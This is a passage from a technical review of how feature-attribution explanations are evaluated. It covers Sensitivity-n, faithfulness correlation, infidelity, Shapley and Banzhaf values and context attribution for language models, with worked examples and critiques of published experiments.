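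The weakness of the pixel version is better explained by its small correlations than by the huge number of possible subsets, which is the explanation Gevaert and colleagues give. They note that 100 subsets are a tiny sample, but the standard error depends on how many subsets are drawn, not on how many exist. With 100 subsets, the noise is similar for true correlations of 0.5 and 0.05, but the signal-to-noise ratio is about 44 for the first and about 0.25 for the second. Removing segments changes the output more than removing pixels does, so the correlation is stronger and easier to detect.

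Their version also wrongly scores a segment by the average of its pixels' scores. It should use the sum, because removing a segment removes all of its pixels. Suppose a model adds up its pixels' contributions, and one segment has a single pixel that contributes 3 while another has ten pixels that contribute 1 each. Removing the segments lowers the output by 3 and 10, but their average scores are 3 and 1. With these two segments, the correlation at n = 1 would be −1 even if every pixel's score were exactly right. Using sums fixes this. If all segments are the same size, sums and averages give the same correlation. The printed formula also averages absolute values, which would turn evidence against the predicted label into evidence for it.

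### The replacement value

The test is most informative about an attribution's predictions when it replaces features with the same baseline the attribution uses. For image tests in general, Gevaert and colleagues compare replacing pixels with the dataset's average pixel value, random values, and a blurred version of the surrounding area. Using the average hardly changes pixels that are already close to it. Random values destroy the information more thoroughly but add sharp specks that real photographs lack. Blurring avoids the specks but may leave some of the information.

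The choice of replacement values matters more in some tests than in others. When Gevaert and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first from ImageNet photographs, the results with average values and with random values had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was only 0.54 when they instead added the highest-scoring pixels to an empty image, a test in which most of the image consists of replacement values.

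Zero is the usual baseline for neural networks. Ancona and colleagues defend it because an input of zeros often produces an output near zero, but they call the choice arbitrary. They add that a baseline has to be a valid input, so the model cannot distinguish a removed feature from one that happens to have the baseline value.

### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the same comparison at one fixed subset size and call the result faithfulness. It is now often called faithfulness correlation, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) calls it "fidelity". Despite its similar name, Sensitivity-max measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, as *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) explains.

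Bhatt and colleagues warn that sampling subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. Their results also show how much depends on the subset size and the baseline. They trained a network on hospital records from the MIMIC database to predict sepsis and tested six attribution methods:

| Method | 10 removed, zero baseline | 10 removed, average baseline | 20 removed, zero baseline | 20 removed, average baseline |
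|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.59 | **0.58** | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | **0.63** |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.51 | **0.68** | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | **0.84** | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

A different method scores highest in each of the four settings. The plain gradient uses no baseline, so its attributions are the same in all four, but its faithfulness ranges from 0.28 to 0.63. Bhatt and colleagues observe that faithfulness rises with subset size until the subset contains all the informative features. With the zero baseline, however, increasing the subset from 10 to 20 features raises faithfulness for only three of the six methods, and DeepLIFT's falls by half.

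Some of this variation may be noise, since the table has no error bars. The experiment as described also departs from the definition, because it correlates the scores with the output on the altered input instead of the fall in output. For a single input, this only reverses the sign of the correlation. But if several inputs are pooled, differences between their original outputs also affect it. Anyone who reports a faithfulness correlation should therefore give the subset size, the baseline and how the inputs were combined.

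### What the correlation cannot detect

A correlation stays the same if every score is doubled. At a fixed n, it also stays the same if every score rises by the same amount c, because every sum then rises by n·c. A correlation of 1 therefore means only that the removal effects are a straight-line function of the sums. For (1, 2, 2) at n = 1, that line is

removal effect = 3 · score − 2

If the forecasts were exact, the slope would be 1 and the intercept 0. Reporting both alongside the correlation would reveal this error and take no extra work. DFKI's catalogue places Sensitivity-n in the same family as infidelity, which uses a squared error and so does depend on the size of the mistakes.

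In the running example, ignoring the slope and intercept leads to some strange verdicts:

| Attribution | Correlation at n = 1 | Correlation at n = 2 | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| (101, 102, 102) | 1 | −1 | 305 |
| (3, 2, 2) | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| (5, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| (5/3, 5/3, 5/3) | undefined | undefined | 5 |

Removing features 2 and 3 lowers the output by 4, but the attribution (5, 0, 0) predicts no change. It still gets a perfect result at n = 2, as does (3, 2, 2), which predicts the change exactly for all three pairs.

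This limitation also weakens one of Ancona and colleagues' conclusions. They conclude that inputs can contain evidence against a label, and that the methods can identify it correctly, because the methods give some features negative scores and the correlations are close to 1 for some values of n. But adding a large enough constant to every score would make them all positive without changing any of these correlations. The experiment with the digit is better evidence. The output rose when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, so those pixels must have been lowering it.

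Features that have no effect can raise the correlation. In the three-feature example, the scores (1, 2, 2) have a correlation of −1 at n = 2. Adding a fourth feature with no effect and a score of zero raises the correlation to 0.71, although the errors for the original pairs are unchanged. The scores partly match the variation that the new pairs add, because removing feature 1 with the fourth feature changes the output only a little, and the sum of their scores is also small. An image with a large irrelevant background can produce a high correlation for the same reason, even if the scores divide the output badly among the pixels that matter.

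The correlation is undefined when either the sums or the falls do not vary. The three-key safe and the three-key door both have scores of 1/3 for each key, so all subsets of the same size have the same sum. Rounding errors may make these sums differ slightly, and software may then print a meaningless number instead of an error. If the falls hardly vary, as when a classifier's probability stays at nearly 1 whatever the analyst removes, the correlation gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. Leaving undefined cases out of an average hides them, so the analyst should report how many there were.

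The test cannot check n = N either, because there is only one subset of all N features, and a correlation cannot be computed from one point. Completeness therefore needs a separate check, and passing it implies nothing about the correlation at smaller sizes. At n = 1 and n = N − 1, there are only N different subsets of each size, so 100 draws at either size from a table with 12 columns are mostly repeats.

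### Inputs unlike the training data

Sensitivity-n, like occlusion, SHAP and many other methods, runs the model on inputs with some features removed. A photograph with half of its pixels painted grey, for example, is unlike anything most image classifiers saw in training, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because it lacks information. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this as a standing criticism of tests that delete features. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the example of a photograph of a camel, in which painting the sky a uniform colour might change the prediction drastically even though the sky played no part in the original prediction.

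Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, and still found it when they kept only some of the relevant areas. When they blacked out irrelevant areas, it changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They call such systematic shifts missingness bias and measure them by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and unaltered inputs. The bias depends strongly on the share of features removed.

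Part of this bias has no effect on Sensitivity-n. If removing any n features lowers the output by 2 more than the loss of information alone would, every drop is 2 larger and the correlation stays the same, though the subset errors change. The bias lowers the correlation when it depends on which features are missing, for example if blacking out the edge of a scan disrupts the model's output more than blacking out the centre.

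Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Sara Hooker and colleagues argued that a drop in performance on such inputs is ambiguous, because it could come from the lost information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed its prediction. On this view, a removal effect is a fact about the model, and it is the fact a user needs if their sensors report zero when they fail.

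Hase and colleagues object for a different reason: people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a model's response to inputs it never saw depends partly on its random initial weights. They imagine a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. An analyst removes a word by replacing it with a mask symbol, so every removal effect depends on the model's output for the mask alone, which the training data did not determine. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "good" a 95% chance of being positive, but one gives the mask 50% and the other 90%. The removal effect of "good" is then 45 percentage points in the first model and 5 in the second, although both give the word itself the same probability.

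The test also favours methods that remove features in the same way as it does. Occlusion has a correlation of 1 at n = 1 even if the replacement value makes no sense, because its scores and the removal effects come from the same altered inputs. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* similarly describes two related tests as a favourable setting for methods that alter the input.

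### More realistic replacements and retraining

One remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible values. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* covers methods such as filling in the missing parts with a generative network and copying values from the original data. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes drawing the missing feature from the values it tends to take given the others. This avoids impossible combinations but changes what the test measures, because features correlated with the missing one partly restore it. It also takes a lot of computation. Ancona and colleagues rejected averaging over plausible image patches because it was extremely slow and only slightly better than a fixed baseline.

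Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on data in which the high-scoring pixels have been replaced, a procedure known as ROAR. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because the retrained model can learn to use other parts of the image. The result then describes the information in the data, not the model that the scores were meant to explain. Retraining also does not guarantee that the model ignores the replaced pixels, since the shape of the area they cover may itself be a clue.

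Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its outputs. They multiply the vector of logits by a matrix and add a constant vector, choosing both so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the originals. Because the bias varies with the share of features removed, they recommend a separate correction for each share. On medical images, text and tables, this often matched or beat retraining or redesigning the model. But they fit the correction to keep the model's original answer even when the evidence for that answer is gone, so it may also remove some real effects of deleting features.

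The simplest form of the correction, which uses a diagonal matrix, does not affect Sensitivity-n if the scale factors are positive. At a fixed n, it rescales and shifts each logit in the same way for every altered input, so the correlation with a given set of scores does not change. A full matrix can change the correlation because it mixes the logits of different classes.

### Models trained on masked inputs

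A more thorough remedy is to also train the model on inputs with missing features. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every example to each training batch, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and made the models much more robust to missing words. It helped more than choosing a better replacement for the missing words. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the random start of training may still have some influence. The procedure also produces a new model, so it cannot help explain a model already in use.

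Some language models train on masked text from the beginning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs, which learns to restore masked words. For each block of text, training uses a random masking rate between 0 and 100%, so the model sees inputs with few, many or nearly all words missing. The model thus learns to treat the mask symbol as the absence of information at a position, so the symbol can serve as the baseline.

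Madsen and colleagues require a faithful attribution to meet two conditions. Validity means that the model's training covered the kind of change used to define the attribution. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of such a change to within a set tolerance. Training on masked text provides validity for removing words, but it does not ensure agreement, which requires the subset error to stay within the tolerance. Even if the model in the running example had been trained this way, removing feature 2 would lower the output by 4, while the feature's Integrated Gradients score would be 2.

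Madsen and colleagues leave room for this gap by defining a word's attribution as the fall in the output when the mask replaces it, which is occlusion, but computing the scores with Integrated Gradients. The model was trained on inputs like those at the two ends of the path from mask to word, but not on the points in between, although they describe the path as running through states on which the model was trained. Those points are mixtures of the mask's numerical code and the word's, which masking whole words in training never produces. A removal test on such a model uses only the kind of input it was trained on, so Sensitivity-n is easier to interpret there than the scores it tests.

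## Measuring the size of the error and comparing criteria

The scores (101, 102, 102) get a perfect correlation on single features although each is about 100 too high. To measure how large such errors are, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a mean squared error, which they call infidelity. Let I be a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the analyst chooses, and let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores. Then

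infidelity = average over I of ( Σ Iᵢ·sᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

The first part is the change in output that the scores predict, and the bracket is the actual change. Zero is the best possible value.

The scores in this formula are per unit of input change, like a gradient, whereas the attributions discussed so far are in units of output. For the investor with a capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, the attributions were 105,000 and 10,000, but the per-unit scores are 1.05 and 10. Removing the first investment means I = (100,000, 0), and 100,000 · 1.05 gives the correct fall of 105,000. Using the attribution in place of the per-unit score would give a fall of 10.5 billion. Dividing an attribution by xᵢ − bᵢ converts it to a per-unit score. Yeh and colleagues call per-unit scores "local" and attributions "global", although most other authors use "local" for explanations of one input and "global" for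 explanations of a whole dataset.

If every perturbation sets some subset of features to the baseline, the units cancel and infidelity is the average squared subset error. Yeh and colleagues also consider other perturbations, which add random noise to the baseline, use several alternative baselines, or remove square patches from an image.

### From completeness to a least-squares fit

Suppose the only perturbation is the full step from the input to the baseline. Infidelity is then the squared gap between the sum of the attributions and the delta, and it is zero exactly when the attribution is complete. As before, infinitely many attributions meet this condition. Each additional perturbation adds another output change to predict from the same scores. Usually no set of scores predicts every change exactly, so the best scores are a least-squares compromise.

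Yeh and colleagues give a formula for this compromise. For each pair of features, let Mᵢⱼ be the average of Iᵢ·Iⱼ, and let cᵢ be the average of Iᵢ times the change in output. The best scores solve

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·sⱼ = cᵢ, for every feature i

They write the right-hand side using Integrated Gradients computed between x − I and x, and describe the solution as a smoothed version of that method. But they note that any scores that sum to the change in output could replace Integrated Gradients. The gradients therefore cancel out, and the solution depends only on the model's outputs. The solution is an ordinary regression of output changes on input changes, without an intercept.

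In the running example, with all seven nonempty subsets weighted equally, each feature belongs to four subsets and each pair of features to two. After multiplying through by 7, the equations are

4a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃ = 16

2a₁ + 4a₂ + 2a₃ = 18

2a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ = 18

The numbers on the right are the total removal effects of the subsets that contain each feature. The solution is (1.5, 2.5, 2.5).

| Attribution | Sum | Infidelity |
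|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 124/7 ≈ 17.7 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 64/7 ≈ 9.1 |
| Occlusion, (1, 4, 4) | 9 | 32/7 ≈ 4.6 |
| Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, (1, 2, 2) | 5 | 16/7 ≈ 2.3 |
| Best fit, (1.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 6.5 | 10/7 ≈ 1.4 |

The best fit is not complete, because it has an error of 1.5 on the full set in exchange for smaller errors elsewhere. Infidelity is in squared units of output and means little by itself, so it helps to compare it with the first row, an attribution that predicts no change. The infidelity of (1, 2, 2) is 13% of that row's, and the best fit's is 8%.

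The order of the rows depends on the distribution of perturbations. If the analyst removes only single features, occlusion has an infidelity of zero and (1, 2, 2) has an infidelity of 8/3. Yeh and colleagues prove that several known methods are each best for a particular distribution: occlusion for single removals, the gradient for very small changes to one feature, and any complete attribution for the single step to the baseline. Anyone who reports a low infidelity therefore has to report the perturbations that produced it.

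### Infidelity on images

In their main experiments, Yeh and colleagues removed random squares from images instead of scattered pixels. They compared standard methods with scores fitted to the removal of squares:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not tested |
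| Scores fitted to squares | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The last row has the lowest error because its scores are chosen to minimise the quantity in the table. The first two rows are more informative about completeness. Integrated Gradients satisfies it and gradient times input generally does not, yet their errors are almost equal on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Yeh and colleagues also averaged each method's scores over noisy copies of the image, a technique called SmoothGrad. This lowered the infidelity of Integrated Gradients on MNIST from 1.88 to 1.72, although the averaged scores may not add up to the correct total. Infidelity fell more for the plain gradient tested with noisy baselines, from 4.12 to 1.84. Across all the methods and datasets, infidelity fell in eleven of twelve comparisons and stayed the same in the other.

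They then asked whether lower infidelity helps people. They built images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at four kinds of explanation and guessed which half each model used.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
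| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Scores fitted to the removal of each half | 0.00 | 88% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity broadly agrees with human performance. But each row is based on 32 guesses, so the first three rows differ by one guess each and are no better than chance. Only the last row supports the conclusion, and its scores were fitted to the question the participants had to answer. The experiment is better evidence for choosing perturbations that match the question than for infidelity as a general measure of quality.

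### The Shapley value as a constrained fit

Requiring completeness turns the regression into a constrained one: minimise the weighted sum of squared subset errors among attributions that sum to the delta. The Shapley value is the solution when a subset of s features out of n has the weight

w(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s)·s·(n − s)]

Kernel SHAP relies on this result. The weight looks arbitrary, but it has a simple interpretation. At the minimum, the difference between any two scores is a weighted average,

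aᵢ − aⱼ = average of [r(T ∪ {i}) − r(T ∪ {j})]

over all sets T that contain neither i nor j. Sensitivity-n demands this equation for every T of one size, which is usually impossible. The fit demands it only on average. There are C(n − 2, s − 1) sets T of size s − 1, and w(s) is proportional to 1 divided by that number, so every subset size has the same total influence on the difference. Averaging first within each size and then across sizes gives the difference between two Shapley values, and completeness fixes the rest.

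For features 2 and 1 of the running example, the bracket is 4 − 1 = 3 when T is empty and 4 − 5 = −1 when T is {3}. The average is 1, so a₂ = a₁ + 1. Likewise, a₃ = a₁ + 1. The attributions must sum to 5, so they are (1, 2, 2).

With three features, subsets of sizes 1 and 2 have equal weights, so (1, 2, 2) is also the best complete attribution when all subsets count equally. Completeness therefore raises the smallest possible infidelity from 10/7 to 16/7. With more features, the two weightings differ a lot. For 20 features, if every subset counts equally, sizes 8 to 12 have 76% of the influence on the difference between two scores, and sizes 1 and 19 have almost none. Under the Shapley weighting, sizes 8 to 12 have 26%, and sizes 1 and 19 together have 11%. The Shapley value may therefore not be the best complete forecast for someone who cares about removing half of the features.

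Yeh and colleagues state the Shapley result as a case of their unconstrained formula, with w(s) as a probability distribution over subsets. This needs correcting because w(s) divides by zero for the full set. In the running example, leaving out the full set gives scores of (1.8, 2.8, 2.8), which sum to 7.4. If the full set has M times the weight of each other subset, the score of feature 1 is (9 + 3M)/(5 + 3M), and the scores of features 2 and 3 are each 1 higher. The scores approach (1, 2, 2) only as M grows without limit, which is why Kernel SHAP gives the full set an infinite weight.

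### The Banzhaf value as an unconstrained fit

Dropping the constraint and adding an intercept gives a different value, the Banzhaf value. A feature's Banzhaf value is its average marginal effect over all subsets of the other features, with each subset weighted equally. It is also the feature's slope in a linear regression of the model's output on the presence or absence of each feature, with an intercept and all 2ⁿ subsets weighted equally. Whichever other features are present, each feature is present in half of the subsets, so its slope is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it.

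For the three-key safe, the output is 1 in one of the four subsets that contain a given key and 0 in the rest. Each key therefore has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, while its Shapley value is 1/3. The Banzhaf values sum to 3/4 rather than 1, so they are not complete. In general, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/k of an interaction term with k features, and the Banzhaf value gives it 1/2^(k−1). These shares are equal for pairs, but the Banzhaf share shrinks much faster as k grows. With ten keys, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 and a Banzhaf value of 1/512.

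The running example has no terms above pairs, so its Banzhaf value is also (1, 2, 2). The regression's forecast of a removal effect, however, includes a constant:

predicted fall = 1 + sum of the scores in S

This forecast is off by 1 for every subset. Even for the empty subset, where nothing has changed, it predicts a fall of 1. Its mean squared error over the eight subsets is 1. Without the constant, the same scores have a mean squared error of 2, and the best fit without a constant, (1.5, 2.5, 2.5), has an error of 1.25. Anyone who presents regression slopes as attributions should therefore report the intercept too.

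### How far evaluation criteria agree

Gevaert and colleagues compared infidelity with other criteria in the image study that introduced Seg-Sensitivity-n. They scored 14 attribution methods with 13 criteria on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most of the criteria were only weakly correlated with one another, as Richard Tomsett and colleagues had found earlier on a smaller set. Different versions of the same criterion were much more strongly correlated. On ImageNet, replacing pixels with a constant or with a blur gave results that correlated at 0.78 to 0.92.

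They infer that the criteria may measure different things, which is plausible, but low correlations can have other causes. They describe correlating the criteria for each method and averaging the results over methods. This shows whether two criteria favour the same images, not whether they favour the same methods. Noise can also lower the correlations. If repeated runs of a criterion correlate at only 0.3, two such criteria will correlate at no more than about 0.3 even when they measure the same thing.

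The comparisons between methods are more direct evidence. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines and takes more computation. On ImageNet, it scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images by most criteria, but on MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every criterion. On several datasets, methods that produce coarse maps did well on different criteria from methods that produce fine-grained maps. Gevaert and colleagues advise testing methods on the dataset at hand, starting with a small pilot study to select criteria whose rankings are consistent across images and that correlate little with one another. This avoids redundant tests, but it doesn't ensure that any of the selected criteria measures what the user wants to know.

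Their version of infidelity also differs from the definition above because they first multiply all scores by whatever factor makes the error smallest, an adjustment they credit to Yeh and colleagues. In the running example, this lowers the infidelity of (1, 2, 2) from 2.3 to 1.4 and that of occlusion from 4.6 to 1.7, which removes most of the difference between them. The factor can be negative, so reversing the sign of every score would not change the result. Rescaling lets us compare methods with different units, but it hides errors in the scores' total and overall sign.

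### Criteria that prefer opposite explanations

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the disagreement has a more fundamental cause than noise. They rewrite eight criteria in one form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one number. Infidelity, for example, draws perturbations from a distribution, computes the squared error of the prediction for each one, and averages these errors.

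Of the eight criteria, only infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the numerical values of the scores. The other six use only which features an explanation selects or how it ranks them. Some test whether removing or disturbing the top features changes the output, and others test whether the top features are enough to maintain it. None of the six can distinguish the scores (1, 2, 2) from (1, 4, 4) or (1, 200, 200), so they cannot test whether the scores add up over subsets.

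Shanklin and colleagues then prove that three of the criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The three are infidelity and two criteria from Jay DeYoung and colleagues, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the top features are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top features are kept, and should be low. Their model has four features and outputs 20 with all of them and 0 with none. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compute infidelity over these single removals and take the two highest-scoring features as the top features.

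| Attribution | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion ranks a different attribution first. Occlusion is exact for single removals, but it comes last on sufficiency because its top two features, 1 and 2, produce an output of only 1 by themselves. It also comes last on comprehensiveness because removing those two features leaves features 3 and 4, which produce 6 by themselves, so the output falls by only 14.

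These attributions sum to 18, 10 and 10, not to the delta of 20, so none of them is complete, but requiring completeness would not end the disagreement. The attributions (12.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5), (4, 8, 6, 2) and (4, 2, 8, 6) all sum to 20 and have the same top features as before, so their sufficiency and comprehensiveness are unchanged. Their infidelities are 0.25, 26.5 and 31.5, in the same order as in the table.

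The running example has a similar conflict. Features 2 and 3 are the best pair to keep, since keeping only them gives an output of 4, but they are the worst pair to remove, since removing them lowers the output by 4 and removing either of the other pairs lowers it by 5.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, such conflicts arise because requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't settle what the explanation means. A list of top features may mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Choosing a criterion then requires deciding which claim the reader will rely on, as Shanklin and colleagues do for the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. Someone who adds up scores to forecast the effect of a removal relies on a numerical claim, which rules out the six criteria that ignore the values.

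### Random ablations of a language model's context

A language model often answers a question from documents in its prompt, and context attribution scores each sentence or passage by its influence on the answer. Removal is more natural here than in images, because deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text. A common criterion is the linear datamodeling score, which researchers first used to attribute a model's behaviour to its training examples. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define it as follows:

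1. Draw random subsets of the passages and delete the rest.
2. For each subset, record the probability that the model assigns to its original answer.
3. Add up the scores of the passages that remain.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the probabilities, which compares only their rank orders.

The score is close to Sensitivity-n, but it can mix subsets of different sizes and uses ranks instead of values. Using ranks makes the result the same for probabilities and their logarithms, but discards more information about magnitude. Over all eight subsets of the running example, (1, 2, 2) and (1, 4, 4) both score 0.81 because their sums put the subsets in the same order. The attribution (3, 2, 2), which sums to 7, scores slightly better at 0.86.

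The mix of subset sizes is also uneven. If each of 20 passages has an even chance of deletion, 74% of the subsets keep between 8 and 12 passages. A high score then shows that the attribution ranks the effects of deleting about half the context, but gives little evidence about the effects of deleting one passage. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate the effects of all single deletions at once.

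Some methods fit their scores to the same kind of data that the criterion uses. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a method called ContextCite, which deletes random sets of sentences, with every set equally likely, and fits a linear function to the model's response. It uses LASSO regression, whose penalty sets many small scores to zero. Without that penalty, and with an intercept and enough samples, the scores would be the Banzhaf values of the fitted output. The scores need not sum to the delta.

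ContextCite has to repeat the deletions for every new answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method called AT2. A language model's attention heads assign weights to earlier words when it produces the next one, and some heads' weights predict influence better than others. AT2 learns one coefficient per head by predicting the effects of random deletions on a set of training examples, then uses these coefficients to combine the attention weights into passage scores for a new answer. They report that it performs about as well as methods that run many deletions for each answer, with much less computation. Both methods are designed to predict the quantity that the linear datamodeling score measures, so the score favors them over methods designed for other purposes. A fair test should at least use deletions that were not used in the fitting.

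A method can also have a high linear datamodeling score and still assign a near-zero attribution to a passage that supports the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that this may happen when the model would have given the same answer anyway from its training. Deleting the passage then changes little, just as removing one key changes nothing when any one of three opens the door. The linear datamodeling score cannot reveal this failure because it also depends on deletions.

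Trinh and colleagues measure how much accuracy the top passages restore by themselves (sufficiency) and how much is lost without them (necessity), both as fractions of the gain from the full context. With Llama 3 8B and a single top passage, the passage chosen by the TokenShapley method restored 0.46 of the gain, but only 0.06 was lost when it was deleted. The passage chosen by another method, TracLLM, restored 0.50, and 0.75 was lost without it. The gap between sufficiency and necessity is therefore large in practice as well as in constructed examples.

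Trinh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on some of the relevant knowledge and compared each method's rankings before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43. They count the low scores as a fault, since a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. But if the attributions are used to predict the effect of deleting passages, the rankings may be right to change. Fine-tuning changes that effect, and an attribution that stayed the same would then have a larger subset error.

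### Scores for a language model's internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions on features inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Theirs describes one layer of GPT-2 Small with 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, on these features to tell whether a sentence from a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They computed SHAP scores for the probes' outputs and averaged them over 2,000 sentences.

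To measure real effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in its preference for the next word "wonderful" over "awful". This is called steering. Across 116 features, they correlated the scores with the effects, first ignoring signs (importance) and then including them (direction):

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 |
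| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

The three importance correlations for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but none of their direction correlations were. The scores for the neural network had passed SHAP's additivity check, so they summed correctly to the change in the probe's output. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed on the neural network, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they identify real effects.

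The results are weaker evidence about subset errors because steering increases a feature, often from zero, rather than removing it. A SHAP score describes the change from a baseline to the feature's actual value. For a linear probe, the predicted effect of increasing a feature is its weight times the size of the increase, which may be why the probe weights predict the direction best.

Averaging scores across sentences also causes positive and negative scores to cancel. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and in the 100 background sentences. Both samples are drawn at random from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is nearly random. The same cancellation affects exact Shapley values for any model, because swapping the input and the baseline reverses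 the sign of every score. One would therefore expect a direction correlation near zero even if the scores for each sentence were perfect.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared scores for individual sentences with the effects of actual removal, setting one feature at a time to zero in 100 sentences. Among the features active in each sentence, SHAP's average correlation with these effects was 0.20 for importance and 0.14 for direction with the linear probe, and 0.08 and 0.09 with the neural network. This is closer to a test of removal effects, but the comparison is still loose because the scores explain a probe's output at the last word relative to an average baseline, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's own output with the feature set to zero at every word. The low correlations could reflect any of these differences as well as errors in the scores. Since only one feature changed at a time,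 they also do not test whether scores add up over groups of features.

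## Conclusions that a correct total does not support

People usually read an attribution to learn which features matter, in which direction they push the output, and which ones to change. Four common ways of reading the scores give wrong answers on some models small enough to check by hand, even when the scores sum exactly to the change in the model's output. In the examples below, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give the same scores, and the baseline is zero unless stated otherwise.

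### Reading a single score

Many readers take a score near zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Consider a hall light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up:

f = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

The light is off both when the two switches are down and when they are up, so the delta is 0. Each switch gets 1 for its own term and −1 for its half of the product, so the scores are (0, 0). Yet flipping either switch alone turns the light on. Each zero is the average of two opposite effects, because raising a switch adds 1 when the other is down and subtracts 1 when the other is up. The light level in the office-occupancy example scored only −0.04 for the same reason.

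A positive score is also often misread as meaning that raising the feature will raise the output. Suppose a model estimates the benefit of a drug as x·(3 − x), where x is the dose. At a dose of 2 the benefit is 2, compared with 0 for no drug. Dose is the only feature, so every complete method gives it a score of 2. But the benefit peaks at a dose of 1.5, so raising the dose above 2 reduces it, and at a dose of 3 it is 0. The score is correct for the change from no drug to a dose of 2, but it can't be used to predict the effect of a slightly higher dose.

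This reading can fail even for a linear model. Suppose a credit score falls by 2 points for every missed payment. An applicant has missed one payment, and the baseline applicant has missed three. Missed payments get an attribution of +4 because she has missed two fewer than the baseline applicant, but missing another would lower her credit score. To recover the direction, the reader has to divide the attribution by the change in the feature: 4/(1 − 3) = −2. In a linear model, this ratio is the slope. In a curved model, the ratio for Integrated Gradients is the average slope between the baseline and the input, which may differ in sign from the slope at the input.

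### Reading several scores together

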